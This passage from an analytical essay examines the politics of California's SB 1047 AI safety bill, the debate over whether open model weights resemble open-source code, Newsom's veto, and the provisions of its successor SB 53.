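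The bill's opponents were also a mixed group. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quoted a critic who called the bill "a play for regulatory capture" by big companies, yet the trade group's own backers include Google. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, which gives the supporters' version, described Andreessen Horowitz's campaign as especially public and confrontational.

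A company may oppose a law that would hurt its rivals even more, because it would rather have no law. So companies' positions on SB 1047 don't rule out that it would have favoured closed laboratories over open ones, but they are strong evidence against Mitra's claim that powerful monopolies were behind the bill. The liability argument is a much stronger case against the bill, and it doesn't depend on anyone having bad motives.

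### How far weights resemble source code

The veto letter contained the term "open-source AI", and some of its signatories compared the bill to a ban on free software. Jacks has been more careful about that comparison than many of his allies. When he discussed Llama 3.1 with Changelog in July 2024, about six weeks before he signed the letter, he reportedly argued that weights and source code are different things.

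His firm had taken this position a year earlier. In June 2023 his partner at OSS Capital, the licensing lawyer Heather Meeker, announced a project to define "open weights". Meeker (2023) mentioned in *Toward an Open Weights Definition* that Jacks had recently posted about the issue and drawn a lot of interest. Sid Sijbrandij, a software entrepreneur, credited the definition to both Meeker and Jacks in *AI weights are not open "source"* (2023). The project's unsigned page, *Open Weights*, describes studying or modifying weights as "non-trivial, or functionally impossible".

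The page exaggerates the difficulty of modification, since companies fine-tune open models all the time. It correctly says that nobody can read weights line by line like code, which undercuts Casado's argument that open scrutiny makes AI safer, though people can still usefully test a downloaded model and study its behaviour. According to Lawfare, outsiders also cannot retrain Llama from scratch because Meta has not published the training data. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) also look beyond the software analogy, and treat computing power, data, source code, weights and system prompts as separate parts of an AI system that may each be more or less open.

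The analogy with open-source software is stronger for independence. A start-up with its own copy of Llama can keep using it even if Meta raises prices or changes its plans. Independence is the benefit that matters most to OSS Capital's companies, and the one SB 1047 might have reduced.

In her announcement, Meeker also wanted licences for weights to follow the open-source rule against restricting users, and she encouraged people who wanted limits on the use of AI to take part in the legislative process. This fits Howard and Ng's preference for regulating uses. Meeker wrote as "we" on behalf of the firm, so the announcement is probably as close as the written record comes to Jacks's reasoning about AI law, though the text is hers and predates SB 1047 by eight months.

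### The veto and SB 53

Newsom's reasons overlapped only partly with the letter's. He objected that the bill singled out models by cost and size, which could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence. He agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. His veto message did not mention open source, so Ng's phrase "victory for open source" describes the result more than Newsom's stated motive.

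One of Newsom's objections, that small models can be as dangerous as large ones, is an argument for wider regulation. If he is right, a better law might cover more developers, including some that OSS Capital funds.

Wiener introduced SB 53 in 2025, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The new law keeps the 10^26 threshold. Developers that exceed it and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework. SB 53 also keeps incident reporting, whistleblower protections and the plan for a public computing cluster. It drops the shutdown requirement, the annual audits and the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

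Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 holds nobody responsible for what others do with released weights, which is the important change for open developers. Its cybersecurity provision covers only unreleased weights. Large companies reacted more calmly than they had to SB 1047. TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* reported that Anthropic endorsed the bill and that Meta called it a step in the right direction, with room for improvement. No statement by Jacks on SB 53 has turned up.

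California made a similar accommodation in a law requiring operating systems to collect users' ages, according to *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026). Volunteer-run projects with no user accounts could not easily comply. After open-source groups objected, legislators exempted systems that anyone may copy, redistribute and modify. Slater argues that duties should match what a developer knows and controls. SB 1047 followed that principle for shutdowns but not for its duty of care.

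SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and no study of its effect on open releases has appeared. Open models have not disappeared. In July, Willison (2026) wrote in *Oxide and Friends* that the Chinese model Kimi K3 could stand "toe-to-toe" with the best closed models.

One Chinese model is little evidence about the effect of a California law, and many other things affect what companies release. But it makes the old argument over SB 1047 more pressing. If open models can match closed ones, start-ups can build on some of the best technology, which is what the bill's opponents wanted to protect. Any dangerous ability in a closed model may also soon be free to download, and a California law that discouraged Meta from publishing weights would not by itself stop a Chinese company from doing so.
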